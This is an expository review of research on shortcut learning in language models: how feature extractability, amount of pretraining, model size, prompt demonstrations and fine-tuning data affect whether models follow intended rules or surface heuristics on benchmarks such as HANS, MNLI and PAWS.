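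In the main experiment, the model had to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because the negation is in the wrong part of the sentence to allow "ever". Instead of learning this rule, a model could learn the shortcut that a sentence with a negation word is grammatical. Other shortcuts used sentence length, verb tense or whether a noun was singular. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs, each with an intended feature and a shortcut, based on three areas of grammar.

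They fine-tuned four pretrained models and a simpler LSTM with pretrained word vectors, starting from 2,000 examples for each pair. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which a model's F-score, a standard measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99. The table gives rank correlations between this share and two measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with higher relative extractability always needed a smaller share of counterexamples.

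| Model | Relative extractability | MDL of the intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

How easily the intended feature could be extracted was alone a poor predictor of whether a model would use it. For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the extractability of the shortcut alone was a much better predictor. All four pretrained models could eventually learn every intended feature, but when the shortcut was much easier to extract, they didn't use the intended feature until the training data contained many counterexamples.

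On a summary page, Lovering and colleagues also report how strongly relative extractability correlates with the average F-score on the test data. The correlation is 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for the LSTM. The LSTM is a weak test of the idea because it could learn only 11 of the 20 intended features even without a competing shortcut.

The twenty pairs are also not fully independent, because they share three areas of grammar. In addition, the two correlated measures overlap. To measure the MDL of an intended feature in English, the researchers trained a model to distinguish counterexamples from sentences with both features. A model has to make the same distinction to stop following the shortcut, so a feature that does well on one measure should tend to do well on the other. This overlap can't fully explain the correlation, however, because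 the MDL of the intended feature alone was a much weaker predictor than the ratio.

Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task, such as parsing, to make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples on the target task.

The results could also explain why Min and colleagues' swapped sentences helped BERT with relative clauses but not with passives. If BERT can extract the structure of a relative clause easily but has difficulty with a passive, a few hundred counterexamples would be enough only for the relative clause. Measuring the MDL of both structures would test this.

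### Reinforcement learning

Many language models are trained further with reinforcement learning, in which they receive rewards for the text they write. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same relation holds at this stage. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a film review to continue. GPT-2 received a higher reward for positive text if the intended feature was present, and for negative text if it was absent. A second language model scored how positive the text was.

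The researchers created the features mainly by adding short prefixes to the prompts. In one task, the intended feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. The table shows what share of the 24,576 training prompts had to be counterexamples for GPT-2 to earn a high reward on new counterexamples.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
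|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |

In the tasks where the intended feature was easiest to extract, GPT-2 scored high on counterexamples even when it had trained on none.

A high reward on counterexamples doesn't always mean that GPT-2 learned the intended rule. In the task about spaces, its reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, which is the right response to a counterexample. So the 50% in the table may be the share of counterexamples needed to make GPT-2 ignore both features.

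Results were also mixed on prompts with only the intended feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 didn't reliably learn to write positive text for these prompts. It may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt.

The experiment has few tasks, and its features are much simpler than the grammar needed for HANS. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature, which they consider normal practice. They got similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text. But they used the smaller model's MDL values for the larger one, so they didn't test whether intended features are easier to extract in larger models.

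### More pretraining and fewer counterexamples

Both experiments compare different features in the same model. To explain why some pretrained models are more robust than others, we also need to know what happens to the same features as pretraining increases. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words.

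They fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks. Each task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, and a rule based on either feature fit every training example.

| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | The first word is "the" |
| The sentence has an adjective | "The" comes before "a" |
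| The sentence has a structure like "Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep" | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |
| | The sentence is in title case |

In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also contained "the", and no other training sentence did. Each test sentence had only one of these features. The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model couldn't succeed by recognizing sentence patterns from training.

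Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic feature on these test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and a score of −1 means it always followed the surface rule.

They then repeated each task with inoculation, which means putting a small, controlled share of counterexamples into training data that otherwise fits the shortcut. They replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences per task (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that fit the linguistic rule and contradicted the surface rule. They fine-tuned models 3,471 times in total, including runs with different learning rates and tests of each feature alone.

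| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly at 0% |

More pretraining therefore reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed from between 30 and 100 to between 10 and 30, and in some tasks to none. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words fall in the same range, but they may differ within it in a way these few shares don't show.

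These figures combine all 20 tasks, and results differed a lot between tasks. When the surface feature was sentence length, most models followed the linguistic rule even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. In the task that paired title case with irregular verbs, models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 1% counterexamples to follow the linguistic rule reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 sentences.

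Nearly all the models with less pretraining did well when Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on each linguistic feature alone, with no competing rule. The exceptions were two features, adjectives and the "eager to sleep" structure, which models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned poorly. The researchers excluded each model from tasks that used a feature it couldn't learn. They conclude that a model learns to represent these features early in pretraining but needs far more text before it relies on them over surface features.

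A simpler explanation is relative extractability. Even if a model can learn a linguistic feature from thousands of clear examples, that feature may still be much harder for it to learn than the presence of "the". Further pretraining might only narrow that gap, without separately teaching the model which features matter. Measuring the MDL of both features in all thirteen models would help test this. If the ratio between them predicted how many counterexamples each model needed, it would be enough to explain the preference for linguistic rules.

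### Model size and pretraining text

Model size can't explain most of this improvement. Warstadt and colleagues also tried smaller models, to prevent overfitting on small amounts of text, but only the models they chose for 1 million words were smaller than RoBERTa-base. Their smaller size may partly explain their poor results. The models pretrained on 10 million words or more were all the same size as RoBERTa-base, yet they needed fewer counterexamples as the amount of text grew. Because their size didn't vary, the experiment can't show whether a larger model would need fewer counterexamples after the same pretraining.

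RoBERTa-base was pretrained on more text than the other twelve models, and its text was also more varied, since theirs came only from Wikipedia and self-published books. The results at 1 billion words come from three separate pretraining runs, but the most striking result, the preference for linguistic rules even without counterexamples, comes from the single run that produced RoBERTa-base.

Tu and colleagues' comparison of BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, which share an architecture, also suggested that more pretraining text helps. A model's design can matter too. Warstadt and colleagues cite a study in which building grammatical structure into the architecture improved judgments of grammaticality more than increasing the amount of text from 1 million to 40 million words did.

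The tasks are also much easier than natural language inference because each linguistic feature has a simple definition, whereas entailment depends on grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. But they are harder in that the shortcut is almost never wrong. At 0.1% inoculation, the sentences that fit the shortcut outnumber the counterexamples by 999 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 among MNLI pairs with full overlap, by McCoy and colleagues' count.

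RoBERTa-base could overcome a ratio of 999 to 1 when the intended rule was about irregular verbs, but when fine-tuned on MNLI, it still failed many of the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut. The scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI can't be the only reason. The intended rule for MNLI must also be harder to extract than word overlap.

### An illustration with two rules

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how an initial preference could change how many counterexamples a learner needs. Suppose a learner must choose between the intended rule and the shortcut, which give different answers on only k training examples. There are two possible labels, and 5% of labels are wrong.

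On all the other examples, the two rules make the same prediction, so these examples favour neither. On a correctly labelled counterexample, the intended rule gives the observed label a probability of 0.95 and the shortcut gives it 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. It's easier to work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because each counterexample then adds the same amount, ln 19, or about 2.94:

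log-odds after training = log-odds before training + 2.94 × k

At log-odds of 0, the two rules are equally likely. At −5, the shortcut starts out about 150 times more likely than the intended rule, and at −20, almost 500 million times more likely. A learner that starts at −20 needs seven counterexamples before the intended rule becomes more likely than the shortcut, because 7 × 2.94 is just over 20. One that starts at −5 needs two. The table gives the probability of the intended rule, in percent, and adds a learner that starts with a slight preference for that rule.

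| Counterexamples (k) | Starting at −20 | Starting at −5 | Starting at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1 | 0.7 | 73 |
| 1 | under 0.1 | 11 | 98 |
| 2 | under 0.1 | 71 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 7 | 65 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 8 | 97 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

The first two learners respond identically to each counterexample and differ only in where they start. But an experimenter who saw only which rule they followed would think the learner starting at −5 generalizes better from counterexamples. Its lead is negligible when k is 0, very large between 2 and 6, and almost gone at 8.

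The learner starting at −5 therefore fits both Tu and colleagues' explanation and the rival one, in which pretraining gives the model a preference for the intended rule. With no counterexamples, only a learner that starts above zero will follow the intended rule.

Label noise also affects how many counterexamples a learner needs. If 10% of labels are wrong, each counterexample adds only ln 9, or about 2.20, so the learner starting at −20 needs ten and the one starting at −5 needs three. This could be partly why counterexamples have less effect in a dataset with noisy labels, such as QQP.

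### How real training differs

In the illustration, only the number of counterexamples matters, because examples that fit both rules cancel out. But when a neural network trains, examples that fit both rules mostly strengthen its reliance on features it already detects easily. Thousands of them can entrench the shortcut before the counterexamples have much effect. This is one reason the counterexamples' share of the training data could matter as well as their number.

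A network can also combine the two rules instead of choosing one. It can follow the shortcut on some sentences and the intended rule on others, or follow the shortcut except on counterexamples it has memorized. Fine-tuning also repeats every counterexample in each epoch, whereas Bayes' rule counts each one once. Longer fine-tuning can therefore change which rule the network follows without any new evidence.

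Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how far networks depart from the statistically best use of two features. In their synthetic data, the intended feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, for example 85%. They made the shortcut easier to detect by multiplying its signal in the input, by a factor of up to 64 in the case they studied most closely. This adds no information about the label, so the scaling would not affect an ideal classifier's predictions.

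Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier did, and could even prefer the shortcut to the more accurate feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias, while adding layers to the nonlinear networks increased it. None of these networks were pretrained, so the results fit the earlier evidence that size helps mainly when it comes with better representations.

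Training settings can change the outcome too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks rely less on shortcuts when the learning rate is higher, meaning that each training step changes the parameters more. It studies data like those of Lovering and colleagues, in which the intended feature always predicts the training label but is harder to learn, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. The illustration leaves out the learning rate, but a comparison between two models could mislead if one of them trained at a rate that suited it better.

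*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as a greedy process in which a network learns the simplest features first and never revisits those choices. It reports that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several small models, do better than a single larger model on data unlike the training set, for both language models and image classifiers. Separate small models may learn different features by chance, and so together use more of the available information than one large model does.

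In the same work, training the members of an ensemble to learn different features succeeded for larger image classifiers but not for language models. Training only on difficult examples didn't help either, because it led to the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or to new shortcuts. So getting a language model to learn the harder features in its data was still an open problem for this approach in 2026.

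### Following the intended rule without counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues found that pretrained models followed the intended rule with no counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut. GPT-2 did the same in the easiest reinforcement learning tasks. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models don't extrapolate to unseen patterns therefore doesn't hold in general.

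RoBERTa-base's results are the most surprising, because some of the shortcuts available to it look very easy to learn. Even when the presence of "the" perfectly predicted the training labels, it usually followed the linguistic rule, and none of the models with less pretraining did so. Across all 20 tasks, however, it followed the surface rule much of the time.

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found a similar preference in models that transform one sentence into another. For example, a model might have to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. A rule based on word order moves the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?". A rule based on sentence structure moves the "is" of the main clause, which gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?". Both rules give the same answer on sentences with only one "is". Pretrained models preferred rules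 based on structure, and this preference came from pretraining, since the architecture alone didn't produce it. It is still unclear whether this preference requires such large models or so much text.

"No counterexamples" here means none in the fine-tuning data. The pretraining text contains ordinary English questions, including some that only the structural rule can explain. A model may therefore have learned from unlabeled counterexamples during pretraining. This possibility makes extrapolation easier to explain, but it means researchers can't rule out the influence of counterexamples just by deleting them from the fine-tuning set.

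The deletion experiments on MNLI gave the opposite result. RoBERTa-large failed nearly all the contradicting HANS pairs when it trained without the exceptions. Both results can hold if the model's preference depends on which two rules are competing. In the illustration, RoBERTa would start above zero when some linguistic features compete with the word "the", and well below zero when sentence structure competes with word overlap. Tu and colleagues' conclusion would then be right about word overlap in models of this size, but too broad as a claim about pretraining.

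### Larger models and improbable sentences

Bandel and colleagues asked whether larger models are better at handling rare cases even before fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written in June 2022, after all the models they tested had been pretrained. They averaged the probabilities that three sizes of GPT-2 assigned to each sentence, then called the top fifth of the sentences "probable" and the bottom fifth "improbable".

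They then hid each word of a sentence in turn and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted it. They summarized the results as perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

| Change in size | Probable sentences | Reduction | Improbable sentences | Reduction |
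|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large | 2.5 to 2.4 | 4% | 11.2 to 9.5 | 15% |
| RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large | 2.4 to 2.2 | 8% | 14.1 to 9.4 | 33% |

The larger models improved most on the improbable sentences. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the same ability could help a larger model learn from the rare training pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. They say one possible reason is that larger models can memorize more, which helps them learn from many small and unusual groups of examples. They present the link to pretraining as speculation.

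The evidence is indirect. An improbable sentence may just contain an unusual name or technical term, and predicting its words is different from learning a rule that contradicts a common pattern. The experiment includes no fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much a model learns from a few labelled counterexamples.

Part of the contrast also comes from using perplexity as the measure. Its lowest possible value is 1, so a perplexity of 2.5 leaves little room for improvement. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. When the figures are converted back to losses, the reductions for BERT are about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and those for RoBERTa are about 10% and 15%. Larger models still improve more on the improbable sentences, but the difference is much smaller than it is in perplexity.

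The larger improvement on improbable sentences appears only as models get bigger. Moving from BERT-tiny to BERT-mini lowered perplexity by 60% on probable sentences and 58% on improbable ones. From BERT-medium to BERT-base, the reductions were 22% and 30%. This at least fits the finding that small versions of BERT hardly improved on HANS as they grew.

A further problem is that RoBERTa-base had a higher perplexity than BERT-base on improbable sentences (14.1 compared with 11.2) but did far better on HANS after six epochs of fine-tuning. The two models divide words into different pieces, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable, and Bandel and colleagues note that a proper comparison would have to correct for this. A more direct test would measure perplexity on rare sentences for many sizes of one model, then fine-tune each size with different numbers of counterexamples. If handling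 rare text well is what helps, the models with the lowest perplexity on rare sentences should need the fewest counterexamples, even among models with similar perplexity on ordinary text.

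## Large language models that are prompted or instruction-tuned

Most people who use a large language model never fine-tune it. They write a prompt that sets out the task, and the model continues it with an answer. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples, called demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so researchers have no task training set from which to delete counterexamples.

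Tu and colleagues' explanation can still hold for a prompted or instruction-tuned model, but the counterexamples must come from somewhere else. They could be in the prompt, because a demonstration can contradict a shortcut just as a training example can. They could be in the data for instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model to follow instructions on many tasks. Or they could be in the pretraining text, since ordinary stories and news reports contain plenty of unlabelled evidence that "the actor paid the judge" and "the judge paid the actor" describe different events.

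Demonstrations are much easier to study than pretraining data, because researchers can change a prompt with almost no effort but have to train a new model to see the effect of changing the pretraining text.

### Results by model size

Models of similar size can perform very differently in recent tests. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports zero-shot results on 42,000 newly generated inference prompts about negation. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably, while OLMo 3 and Granite managed only parts of it. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly every input the same label. A model that did this on HANS, always answering "entailment", would appear to use the word-overlap shortcut even if it had only failed to follow the prompt.

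Larger models did better in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tests inference about phrasal constructions, grammatical patterns that carry a meaning of their own. With one demonstration from the same dataset, Llama 3 8B scored 65% and Llama 3 70B scored 84%, while GPT-3.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o scored 90%. The smaller models gained more from such demonstrations, perhaps because the larger ones already did well without them.

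Surface similarity still seems to affect accuracy. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to be less accurate on inferences about metaphors when the premise and hypothesis were less alike. But the similarity measure counts the character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and longer sentences usually need more. The models also did worse on longer sentences, so length may explain part of the effect.

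*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu et al., 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning on HANS. The 405-billion-parameter model did best, followed by the 70-billion and 8-billion models. All three did poorly with zero-shot prompts and much better with even one demonstration. The demonstrations apparently came from HANS itself, so about half would have contradicted the shortcut. The improvement may therefore come partly from counterexamples in the prompt and partly from the model learning what kind of answer to give.

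*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. The table shows their zero-shot results, averaged over the three parts of HANS.

| Model | Fits shortcut | Contradicts shortcut | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
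| Llama 3 8B | 83.9 | 59.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.6 | 49.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts with ordinary prompts, but these figures only partly support this. On pairs that contradict the shortcut, Llama 2 70B did slightly better than Llama 2 7B, and the 13B version did worst. Llama 3 70B did about 10 points worse than Llama 3 8B on these pairs, but about 9 points better on pairs that fit the shortcut. Llama 3 70B was therefore more inclined than the 8B version to answer "entailment", but no worse at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

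The effect of size also varied across HANS. Llama 3 70B got 96.8% of the contradicting lexical-overlap pairs right, compared with 89.2% for Llama 3 8B. But it got only 11.1% of the contradicting constituent pairs right, compared with 40.1% for the 8B model. In a pair of this second type, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" doesn't entail "The student waited".

The biggest improvement in the table came from a newer generation of models. Llama 3 8B scored about 15 points higher on average than Llama 2 70B, despite having about a ninth of the parameters. Newer generations differ from older ones in pretraining text and instruction tuning, either of which could have supplied more counterexamples.

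### Step-by-step reasoning

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 76.3% on the contradicting pairs but fell from 92.6% to 73.9% on the supporting pairs, so its average rose by about four points. Llama 3 8B also shifted towards answering "non-entailment", and its average fell by about two points. GPT-4's average hardly changed.

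Writing out its reasoning doesn't stop a model from following the shortcut. One model was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers". It wrote that the hypothesis restated the premise, and answered "entailment". In another example, a model misread "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as a statement about what the doctors believed the managers had done. That mistake looks more like poor parsing than word matching, although a written explanation may not show how the model reached its answer.

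### Paraphrases and negation

As with fine-tuned models, size made little difference on PAWS. With zero-shot prompts, the three Llama 2 models scored between 49.5% and 52.0% on paraphrases with high word overlap. GPT-4 scored 64.2%, lower than GPT-3.5's 74.3%.

Earlier tests of GPT-3 also suggest that performance doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports that a version with 6.7 billion parameters and an older version with 175 billion both did far worse on QQP and PAWS than the version in the main experiments. On HANS, GPT-3 still had large gaps in accuracy between pairs that support the subsequence and constituent shortcuts and pairs that contradict them.

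Yuan and colleagues tested negation by adding an obviously true phrase such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. They attribute this to the association between negation words and contradiction. The odd phrase might also have confused the model in other ways, since adding phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", lowered its accuracy to 67.4%.

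### Ordinary demonstrations and counterexamples

Demonstrations from ordinary data can make a prompted model rely more on the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues added three random MNLI examples to the prompt and retested the models on HANS.

| Model | Fits, no demonstrations | Contradicts, no demonstrations | Fits, three from MNLI | Contradicts, three from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 58.6 | 56.0 |
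| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 92.4 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 99.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 93.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 87.5 |

Here the larger Llama 2 models clearly did worse on the contradicting pairs. With demonstrations, Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" almost every time. But three random MNLI examples would rarely include a pair with full overlap, so the model probably didn't learn the shortcut directly from the prompt. The demonstrations may have made the model treat the task as MNLI, or made it more likely to answer "entailment" in general. Three different examples might have had a different effect.

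For GPT-3.5, Yuan and colleagues then tried demonstrations from the same parts of HANS as the test pairs.

| Demonstrations | Fits shortcut | Contradicts shortcut | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| From MNLI | 93.8 | 23.8 | 58.8 |
| From HANS | 83.4 | 60.5 | 72.0 |

They conclude that even with the HANS demonstrations, GPT-3.5 did worse than with none. Their figures don't support this for HANS as a whole, since accuracy stayed about the same on the contradicting pairs and rose by 18 points on the supporting pairs. GPT-3.5 became much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, so a few relevant examples in the prompt seem to help. However, the demonstrations and test pairs came from the same templates, and this comparison used only one model.

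One-sided demonstrations can also teach a new shortcut. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used HANS examples to build prompts in which a certain kind of sentence always appeared with the label "entailment", or always with "non-entailment". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both picked up false rules about passives and certain verbs, but similar prompts about relative clauses had little effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4. Both models generally benefited from counterfactual demonstrations, which pair a slightly changed sentence with its correct label.

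Fine-tuned BERT had made the same kind of mistake with passives. In prompts, as in fine-tuning, counterexamples seem safer alongside similar examples with the other label.

### Demonstrations that fit two rules

A prompt usually has far too few examples to rule out every alternative to the intended rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied which rule GPT-3 follows when the demonstrations fit two rules equally well. For example, if every review labelled 1 is a positive film review and every review labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, the label could refer to sentiment or subject.

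Each prompt had 16 demonstrations with the uninformative labels 0 and 1. Si and colleagues then tested the model on 1,200 examples where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. This tests extrapolation relative to the prompt, since no demonstration separates the rules.

The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed a competing feature instead of entailment on MNLI. Davinci had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-002 had also been instruction-tuned. A figure below 50% means the model usually followed entailment.

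| Competing feature | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Full word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Hypothesis longer or shorter than premise | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Davinci is hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa-large, but it still followed word overlap on most of the test pairs. Pretraining at that scale evidently did not give it a reliable preference for entailment over overlap. With the same kind of prompt, text-davinci-002 followed entailment 60.8% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed it to similar tasks. If so, that tuning may have supplied the counterexamples missing from the prompt. The two models also differ in pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause of the difference.

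Si and colleagues tried four ways to steer the models. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels, added an instruction stating the rule, added a short explanation to each demonstration, or replaced half of the demonstrations with examples that contradicted the competing rule. The table gives the share of test examples on which each model followed the intended rule, averaged over tasks on inference, question answering and toxic comments.

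| Change to the prompt | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Meaningful labels | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Eight counterexamples | 52.4 | 68.5 |

The counterexamples helped, but much less than we would expect if the models learned from demonstrations as they do from fine-tuning. Although half of the demonstrations contradicted the competing rule, Davinci followed the intended rule only slightly more than half the time. In fine-tuning, Min and colleagues' 405 swapped sentences changed BERT's behaviour considerably. The effect may have been smaller here because eight demonstrations are too few.

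For text-davinci-002, an instruction worked better than the counterexamples. An instruction contains no new examples, so it can help only if the model has already learned some version of the intended rule and needs a cue for when to use it. Si and colleagues likewise suggest that prompting works partly by helping a model recognize a task it has already learned. Counterexamples in a prompt may therefore mostly select a rule that the model learned during earlier training.

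Some preferences were hard to change in either direction. When Si and colleagues told text-davinci-002 to label pairs by word overlap, the share it labelled that way fell slightly, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Eight demonstrations that favoured overlap raised the share to only 51.9%.

### When fine-tuning brings the shortcut back

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model rely more on word overlap. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) first tested pretrained models on HANS without training them on labelled examples, using the same kind of fill-in-the-blank prompt as Rajaee and colleagues. They then fine-tuned the models in that format on samples from MNLI. The table shows accuracy before and after training on 512 examples per label.

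| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 43.5 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 50.1 |
| BERT-large | 45.3 | 70.9 | 55.4 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 74.4 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |

All four models got much better at MNLI and worse at HANS. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell below 10% on pairs that contradict the shortcut and reached 100% on pairs that support it. Other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. After Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SNLI, its accuracy on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparatives fell from 64.7% to 50.1%.

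Before fine-tuning, the models didn't follow the intended rule very well. RoBERTa-large got only about half of the MNLI pairs right, and its 62.6% on HANS was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But it could tell entailment from non-entailment to some extent, and it lost much of that ability on HANS after fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-large did much better on HANS, at 77.1%, when Tu and colleagues trained it on all of MNLI. The studies used different training methods, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fall followed by a rise makes sense if the model needs counterexamples. By McCoy and colleagues' count, a sample of 1,536 pairs (512 per label) would have about eight full-overlap pairs that fit the lexical-overlap rule and one that contradicts it. All of MNLI has a few hundred that contradict it. Fine-tuning data can therefore create a shortcut or remove one, depending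 on how many counterexamples it contains.

Training longer on the small samples didn't help. Accuracy on the contradicting pairs dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed low. Extra epochs did help when Tu and colleagues trained on all of MNLI. The difference fits their explanation, because extra epochs can help a model learn from counterexamples only if the training set has them.

Utama and colleagues found that they could prevent part of the damage by keeping the parameters close to their pretrained values. They trained with

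loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × (λ ÷ 2) × the sum of (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* is its pretrained value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight α rises during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. With this method, RoBERTa-large scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. Freezing the lowest 18 layers gave 61.6% on HANS but reduced MNLI accuracy to 76.5%.

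The penalty adds no counterexamples, so the 5.4-point gain on HANS must come from something the model had already learned in pretraining. This supports the rival view that pretraining gives a model some preference for the intended rule. But the preference was weak, and ordinary fine-tuning on a small sample largely overrode it. Some of Mosbach and colleagues' much larger OPT models did well on HANS after training on 16 examples, perhaps because their preference was stronger or because such a small sample did less to override it.

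### The share of counterexamples in fine-tuning data

Experiments on a language model with eight billion parameters show that a large share of counterexamples in the training data doesn't always remove a shortcut. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for an invented patient. Some case descriptions included an early suggestion about the diagnosis that added no medical evidence. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one and wrong in 30%, so counterexamples to following it were common.

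The model still relied on the suggestions. It got 65.8% of test cases right without a suggestion, but only 37.0% of the same cases right with a wrong one. One likely reason is that following the suggestion would have been right 70% of the time in training, slightly more often than the model was right from the medical evidence on test cases. Counterexamples penalize a shortcut, but a model may keep using it until it can answer more accurately from the intended evidence.

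In another experiment, the training data had no counterexamples. Each of the 200 examples gave two numbers, and the answer could be found either by adding two to the first or by subtracting two from the second. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was tested on examples where the two rules gave different answers. It followed the first rule on 65.3% of them and the second on the other 34.7%.

Gao and colleagues then tried to supply the missing information in words. Their method uses each training example in three forms: alone, after correct advice such as "use the first number", and after misleading advice. Training makes the correct answer more likely in the first two forms and less likely in the third. The model followed the intended rule on 96.3% of test examples when that rule used the first number and on 100% when it used the second, even though the test prompts contained no advice.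 Simply adding the correct advice to every training example gave 54.2% and 51.6%.

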